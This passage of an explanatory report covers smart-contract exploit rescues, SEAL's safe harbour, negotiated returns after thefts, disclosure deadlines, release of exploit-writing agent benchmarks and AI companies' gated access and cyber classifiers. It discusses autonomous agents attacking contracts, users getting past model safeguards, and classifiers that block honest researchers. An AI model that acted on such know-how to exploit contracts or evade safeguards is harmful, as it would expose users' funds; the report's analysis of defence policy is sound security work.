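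The list also leaves out a rescue at the DeFi project Panoptic that Vora and colleagues include in their review of 2025. It also omits a 2026 case, described by zkSecurity, in which white hats rescued about $1.5 million from a project that had set up its cryptography incorrectly. Someone took 5 ether from another project with the same mistake and kept it.

White hats who rescue funds take a legal risk. They have to use the same flaw a thief would, which a court could treat as unauthorised access to a computer, and they hold other people's money until they return it. If they ask permission first, a thief may take the funds before they can.

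### SEAL's safe harbour agreement

SEAL wrote a standard agreement to remove the risk that white hats are sued for rescuing funds during an attack. A project adopts it in advance, and it covers any white hat who follows its terms, even if they sign nothing. The project lists the contracts it wants to protect, an address for returned money, the reward, and whether rescuers must prove their identity. The project and its users give up the right to sue rescuers who follow the terms.

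Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* gives the current standard terms. White hats must return the money within 72 hours and receive 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million. Projects can change the reward. Lido raises the cap to $2 million and Euler, a lender, to $2.5 million, according to Cantina. Both require white hats to return everything before receiving a reward.

By 1 September 2025, 12 projects with $20 billion in deposits had adopted the agreement, according to DL News. SEAL now lists 33 adopters with more than $60 billion, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. These adopters hold a large part of the money in DeFi, though SEAL's total may date from before deposits fell in the autumn. They are still a small share of projects, since Immunefi alone protects more than 650.

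The agreement covers only attacks that are under way or about to start. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* tells readers in an emergency, "If you have time to read this, you have time to responsibly disclose." This limit makes sense because a general right to empty faulty contracts would give thieves an excuse. But the restriction also excludes the typical result of an AI scan, a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting. The white hat who emptied the first contract from the October scan would probably have had no protection even if its owner had adopted the agreement.

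There are several other legal limits, which the full text, Security Alliance's *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials*, sets out in a version from 2023:

- Police and regulators are free to act, because a private agreement cannot bind them.
- Token holders govern many DeFi projects by vote, and the law may not recognise such a group as able to make a contract. In the worst case the agreement binds only those who voted for it or otherwise consented.
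- Users consent through the terms of service of the websites they use to reach the project. Someone who uses the contract directly may never have accepted those terms.
- Protection ends if the white hat acts negligently or breaks any relevant law.
- Three arbitrators in Singapore settle disputes over whether a white hat deserves a reward.

The last provision is of little use to people who rescue small sums. One white hat saved $90,200 of Balancer's money on Arbitrum. Ten percent of that is about $9,000, which is probably less than a dispute before three arbitrators would cost. SEAL has since added a legal defence fund that pays eligible researchers' fees.

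The agreement also makes an exception for traders whose bots watch pending transactions and automatically get ahead of profitable ones. Without its owner knowing, such a bot can take money that a thief was trying to steal. The owner can still qualify for protection and a reward by returning the money within 72 hours. The exception does not cover an AI agent that searches contracts for flaws and starts an attack on its own, so the agreement gives that agent's owner no protection or reward.

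A thief could also start an attack from one account and "rescue" the money from another. The agreement excludes this, but proving that two anonymous accounts belong to the same person can be hard. Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* therefore advises projects to cap the rescue reward at or below their maximum bounty, so that a fake rescue pays no better than an honest report. Lido caps both at $2 million.

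### Negotiated returns

A project that has lost its money can offer the thief a share for returning the rest. On 9 July 2025 someone took about $42 million from GMX, an exchange for leveraged trading, through an old version of its contracts. GMX offered a 10% "white-hat" bounty and gave the thief 48 hours to accept, according to The Defiant's *GMX Hacker Returns $40 Million After Accepting 10% Bounty*. It also promised not to sue. In a public message on the blockchain, GMX told the thief that anyone who accepted could spend the bounty freely. The thief replied, "ok, funds will be returned later".

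The thief returned about $40.5 million and kept about $5 million, according to The Record's *Hacker returns cryptocurrency stolen from GMX exchange after $5 million bounty payment*. These sums total more than the theft because the thief had exchanged most of the stolen funds for about 11,700 ether, whose price then rose by roughly a tenth. GMX later paid users about $44 million in compensation, including $2 million from its own treasury, according to FinanceFeeds' *GMX to Distribute $44 Million to Users After July Exploit*.

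For GMX's users, this was a much better result than most victims get. The trouble is what it tells the next person who finds a flaw worth $42 million:

| What the finder does | What the finder receives |
|---|---|
| Reports it to a bounty programme with a $1 million cap | $1 million |
| Rescues the money during someone else's attack, on SEAL's standard terms | $1 million |
| Takes the money and negotiates, as at GMX | about $5 million |
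| Takes the money and keeps it | up to $42 million |

SEAL's advice about caps removes the reason to fake a rescue, but projects still have a reason to negotiate because a thief who already holds the money has the stronger position. Each project that pays acts reasonably, since refusing would leave its own users worse off. But each deal encourages the next thief, which harms other projects.

The word "bounty" is used both for rewards to people who report a flaw and for payments to thieves who return money. When a thief returned most of the money taken from Poly Network in 2021, the company publicly thanked "Mr. White Hat" and offered $500,000, which the thief declined (Fortune, 2021). Someone who reports a flaw leaves the money in place and lets the owner decide what the warning is worth, but an owner negotiating with a thief no longer has that choice. SEAL's agreement keeps rewards separate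 from such negotiated payments by fixing the reward before any attack begins. Counts of bounties used as evidence of honest reporting should leave out payments like GMX's.

Thieves who make such deals can still be prosecuted. Avraham Eisenberg, who took about $110 million from Mango Markets, returned $67 million in exchange for the platform's promise not to go to the police. US prosecutors charged him with fraud anyway. The person who robbed GMX could also face charges if investigators identify them.

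### Why nobody may test on a live contract

Bug bounty platforms avoid part of this confusion by barring researchers from testing on live contracts. Under Immunefi's standard rules, researchers may not test on any public blockchain, including public test networks, and must use a private copy. A successful test on the live contract would move real money, so it would be hard to distinguish from theft. It would also be public, and a bot could copy it within seconds.

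SEAL's agreement makes no exception for tests. According to ENS's *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, a proposal to the service's token holders, it is not meant for routine security testing or bounty reports. The rule is a small burden on honest researchers, because they can test on a simulated chain. It matters more when an agent does the testing. A person who runs an agent unattended should give it no keys or funds on the real network, so that a mistaken command can't turn a test into a theft.

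### Shorter deadlines for flaws found with AI

In November 2026 two of the organisations that report the most serious flaws in ordinary software shortened their disclosure deadlines. Silvanovich announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for users to install a fix. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's period from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in 2027.

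Both do this mainly because it has become more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve. In one recent case, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

A simple model shows how much a shorter period can help. Suppose that someone else finds half of all flaws of a certain kind within 30 days, and that the risk of this is the same every day. The chance that someone else has found a flaw after t days is then 1 − 2^(−t/30).

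| Waiting period | Policy | Chance of a second finder |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Project Zero until February 2027 | 88% |
| 60 days | Project Zero from February 2027 | 75% |
| 45 days | Anthropic from 2027, less serious flaws | 65% |
| 30 days | Anthropic from 2027, serious flaws | 50% |
| 4 days | None (time before the theft in the October scan) | 9% |

The 30-day figure is an assumption, and the risk varies widely between flaws. Even so, in the model, cutting the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 makes little difference when rediscovery is this fast. Project Zero is moving gradually because software companies warned that a sudden change would expose users to unpatched flaws.

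None of these policies was written for smart contracts, and applying one directly could do harm. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, and publishes when the deadline passes. For an abandoned contract, that would mean publishing a working method for taking the deposits after 30 days. The policy allows exceptions for security reasons, and a contract that still holds money should be one of them. Bringing in an outside coordinator is more useful than publishing, but for a live contract the researcher should do it within hours.

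Anthropic's public ledger uses another method that would suit contracts. Before notifying a maintainer, the company can publish a hash of its finding, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the full report against it later. A researcher who did this for a contract flaw could prove they knew of it by a certain date without naming the contract. After a theft, the hash would help settle who found the flaw first, but it couldn't prove that the researcher wasn't the thief.

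The policies also limit bulk reporting. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings, has a person review most reports, and labels those that came from AI. It says that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had repaired 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, but even developers who can edit their code freely are struggling to keep up.

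Disclosure deadlines have not always been kept either. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that 10 of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. For ordinary software, such delays reduce the pressure on developers, but they may also protect users who have no patch to install.

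Copied contracts make bulk reporting even harder. The same flaw may exist in a hundred contracts with a hundred owners, and Anthropic's policy for widespread flaws is to notify everyone affected before publishing. If the flaw takes minutes to exploit, warning a hundred anonymous owners would probably also alert a thief. OpenAI's plan suits this case better because it bases early warning on an organisation's ability to protect others, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. Under that plan, a team like SEAL would be told before most owners.

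OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to repair systems that they own or have authority to manage but can no longer log in to. An owner who has lost the key to a faulty contract faces the same choice. White hats already exploit flaws to protect other people's money, often without authority to manage the contracts that hold it.

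## Who gets the models and the benchmarks

Researchers decide whether to publish the software that turns a general language model into an agent for attacking smart contracts, and AI companies decide who may use their strongest models and for what. Both decisions affect what other people's agents can do.

### Publishing the tools

SCONE-bench, EVMbench and ReX all put their work in public, with different limits.

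When Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench in December 2025, they acknowledged that it could help thieves. They argued that thieves already have strong financial reasons to build such tools, so publication mainly helps developers, who can test their contracts before deployment. They released the benchmark immediately and promised the full harness, the software that runs the agent and its tools, within weeks. Cheng and colleagues announced the release of the harness and dataset on 22 May 2026.

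This argument is convincing for skilled thieves but weaker for people who could not build a harness. If SCONE-bench's tools are much of the reason agents did so much better there than in Peng and colleagues' test, a novice gains a lot by downloading them. That gain should shrink because newer agents can write more of the harness themselves.

If the harness had equipped many new thieves, thefts through code flaws should have risen after its release on 22 May. CertiK's monthly count was about the same in November as in the first half of the year, which was mostly before the release. That fits the claim that thieves didn't need the harness, although falling deposits could have hidden an effect. A better test would give two groups of novices the same model, give only one group the harness, and compare how many recent thefts each could reproduce on a simulated chain.

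The December publication also included exploit code for the two live flaws the agents had found. Other people had already exploited both by then, but the code could still help someone attack another contract with the same mistake.

OpenAI released EVMbench's tasks, tools and scoring software. The benchmark uses only flaws that were already public, which avoids revealing new ones, and runs the attacks on an isolated private chain, so an agent cannot attack a real contract during a test. These precautions do not restrict what people do with the tools afterwards, and they make the scores a poorer guide to attacks on live contracts.

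A publicly known flaw can still exist in a live contract because developers copy one another's code. OpenAI could have searched for live copies of the 117 flaws in its benchmark and warned their owners before the release, but its announcement does not mention such a check. This objection to the release would be much weaker if a search now found no copies holding money.

ReX comes from a different group, Xiao and colleagues at the University of New South Wales and the Australian research agency CSIRO. They took their real contracts, which already had working exploits, from public incident reports, and said they would release no new exploits. However, they planned to publish their code and prompts once a venue accepted the paper. A system that writes exploits is more useful to a thief than an old exploit for a contract that is already empty.

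Their results partly support both sides. Success depended mainly on the model and the kind of flaw, and less on changes to the prompts, so publishing the prompts may do little to help thieves. But the automated aids in ReX raised the success rates of weaker models, which are often the cheapest and least restricted. Measuring that gain on models that anyone can download would show how much the release helps a thief.

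Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders check it. OpenZeppelin could dispute four of the vulnerabilities listed in EVMbench, and Peng and colleagues could show that its exploit scores were unstable, only because OpenAI had released the benchmark. These checks matter because companies that sell models publish many of the scores. Researchers could publish the test cases and scoring rules and give the agent's tools only to defenders, but they would then have to decide who counts as a defender.

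### How AI companies restricted access in 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology and security companies, Nolan (2026) reported. The group had about 50 members. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), members found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within two months, and Anthropic then added about 150 organisations.

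Anthropic also set up the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals. AppSec Santa (2026) dates its launch to around mid-April.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The company describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected defenders received, but with extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests related to cyberattacks and some other dangerous subjects, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic says they sometimes catch harmless requests.

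Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, fearing that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government first cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders (Fortune, 2026). General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Most defenders who relied on these models had to use something else for nearly three weeks.

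OpenAI began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but OpenAI offered its most permissive model only to vetted groups. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of approved customers and rated the model's hacking ability Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these schemes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

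Both companies also subsidise defence. OpenAI pledged $10 million in credits for its models when it announced EVMbench, and was offering $1 billion by September, according to *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026). At the $1.22 per contract that Xiao and colleagues paid in their October 2025 scan, $10 million would pay for about eight million scans, so lack of money is a poor explanation for why any contract hasn't been scanned. But someone has to apply for the credits, and an abandoned contract has no team to do so.

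### When blockchain firms got access

The first Glasswing group included the bank JPMorgan Chase but no crypto company, according to Protos' *Secret Claude model ‘better than all but the most skilled humans’*. Anthropic's criteria help to explain this. For most Glasswing partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few DeFi projects have nearly that many users, even if they hold billions of dollars.

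Payward, which owns the crypto exchange Kraken, announced on 17 August that it had joined Glasswing and received access to Mythos 5 (Payward, 2026). Glasswing had begun more than four months earlier. Payward planned to scan its own systems and report flaws in shared open-source code to the maintainers. DeFi contracts benefit from this only indirectly. No DeFi lender or contract audit firm seems to have announced similar access, though some members may not have disclosed it.

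Auditors could still use strong public models, such as the one that helped find the Zcash error in May. On 21 August Anthropic also let its enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of findings and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions.

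By October the verification programme had three tiers and included a Mythos model. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* suit a company that protects its own software better than they suit the people who check smart contracts:

- Bounty hunters can apply as individuals, but only for the lowest tier, Defense Access.
- An approved organisation may work on its own code. An audit firm, which works on its customers' code, needs a second approval.
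- Companies cannot yet get approval to sell a scanner built on this access, although they can register their interest.

The rules invite bounty hunters to apply but describe the access as covering an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Bounty hunters usually own none of the code they examine, and the rules do not explain how the limit applies to them.

### The same request from an owner and a thief

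OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that to widen access, it needs more confidence about who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether they have permission. These facts can separate a hired tester from an attacker when the target is a company's private server, because the tester has an agreement with the server's owner. But anyone may read a verified smart contract, and nobody needs permission to run a private copy of it.

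An owner, a bounty hunter and a thief can all make the same request. They differ only in what they do afterwards, which the AI company does not see in the conversation.

Identity checks can deter thieves, because a thief who has given a company a passport and left a record of requests takes a much larger risk than an anonymous one. But the checks also exclude honest people. Many contract researchers use pseudonyms, including some of the white hats who have rescued funds. Anthropic says it must be able to confirm an organisation's identity, so a project whose developers stay anonymous probably cannot qualify.

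Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to review code and find flaws in their own code, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt work such as confirming that an exploit works. Bounty programmes usually require that confirmation, so an unverified bounty hunter may find a flaw but be unable to prove it with the same model. The hunter then loses the reward, and the project may receive only a vague report. The classifiers cannot tell unverified bounty hunters from thieves, so they slow both, and Anthropic evidently considers this tradeoff worthwhile.

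Blockchains offer evidence of authority that other software lacks. A developer can prove control of a contract by signing a message with the key that manages it. Bounty programmes publish lists of the contracts that researchers may examine, and an AI company could treat a listing as permission to write a proof of concept on a private copy. Anthropic's October rules require neither a signature nor a listing. Neither check would help with abandoned contracts, which may have no working key and no bounty. For those, the best available applicant is probably an organisation such as SEAL, which can prove its identity and has experience of rescues.

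Anthropic's other approach is to share a model's results without giving access to the model. It argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if people receive only a patch or an alert. This works well when a flaw is difficult to turn into an attack, as it is in a browser. But some smart contract flaws take little further work to exploit once found, so even a plain description is sensitive. A suggested patch is also useless to an owner who cannot change the code. The approach protects more against price manipulation, which agents have found easier to spot than to exploit.

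After a theft, an AI company's records can help if the company searches them for conversations about the robbed contract before it deletes them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that models of this level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. In June the company added that rivals might release such models without safeguards against misuse.

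The first half of that forecast came true early. On ExploitGym, a test in which models must turn known flaws in common software into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17.5%), or 25% if attacks through other flaws count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* covered on 11 August, scored 32.1%, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in November. A second company had probably overtaken Mythos Preview about four months after Glasswing began, though the test conditions may have differed.

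Both companies still restrict these models. Anthropic offers its newest one, Mythos 5.2, only through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. The public can use closely related models, such as Fable 5, with safeguards. Whether Mythos-level hacking is "widely available" depends on how well those safeguards work. Anthropic says that perfect safeguards do not seem possible today and that it also relies on monitoring.

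Restricting access to Mythos Preview withheld much less capability for attacking smart contracts than for attacking other software. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the same tools. But together, models already on public sale could apparently exploit 11 of the 12 contracts in the updated SCONE-bench.

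Open-weight models weaken the case for restriction further, because anyone can download and run them, and no company can verify or monitor their users or withdraw the models later. In CyberChainBench, published in June, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote exploits almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was on sale by February, but it was further behind at finding flaws. On this evidence, restricting a model delays thieves from getting a similar ability to exploit smart contracts by only some months, and perhaps longer if they also have to find the flaws.

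A lead of a few months over other companies' models is valuable if defenders use it. Glasswing's members scanned their own code during that time, but Payward joined only in August, and bounty hunters could not apply for Mythos-class access until the autumn, by which time much of the lead had gone. Even earlier access would have done little for contracts that nobody can repair, except give someone time to move the money before an attacker took it.

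However, contract thefts have not surged since the general release of strong models with safeguards, while confirmed critical reports to Immunefi have multiplied. Safeguards could produce this pattern if they stopped more exploits than reports. The fall in DeFi deposits could also explain why thefts did not surge, because thieves had less to steal.

AI companies have the data that could show which of these explanations is right. They could publish how many verified users work on smart contracts, how often the classifiers block requests about contracts, and how many of the blocked requests come from people who later pass verification. If most do, the safeguards are mainly delaying honest researchers, and the companies could offer verification sooner to people with a record of paid bounty reports.
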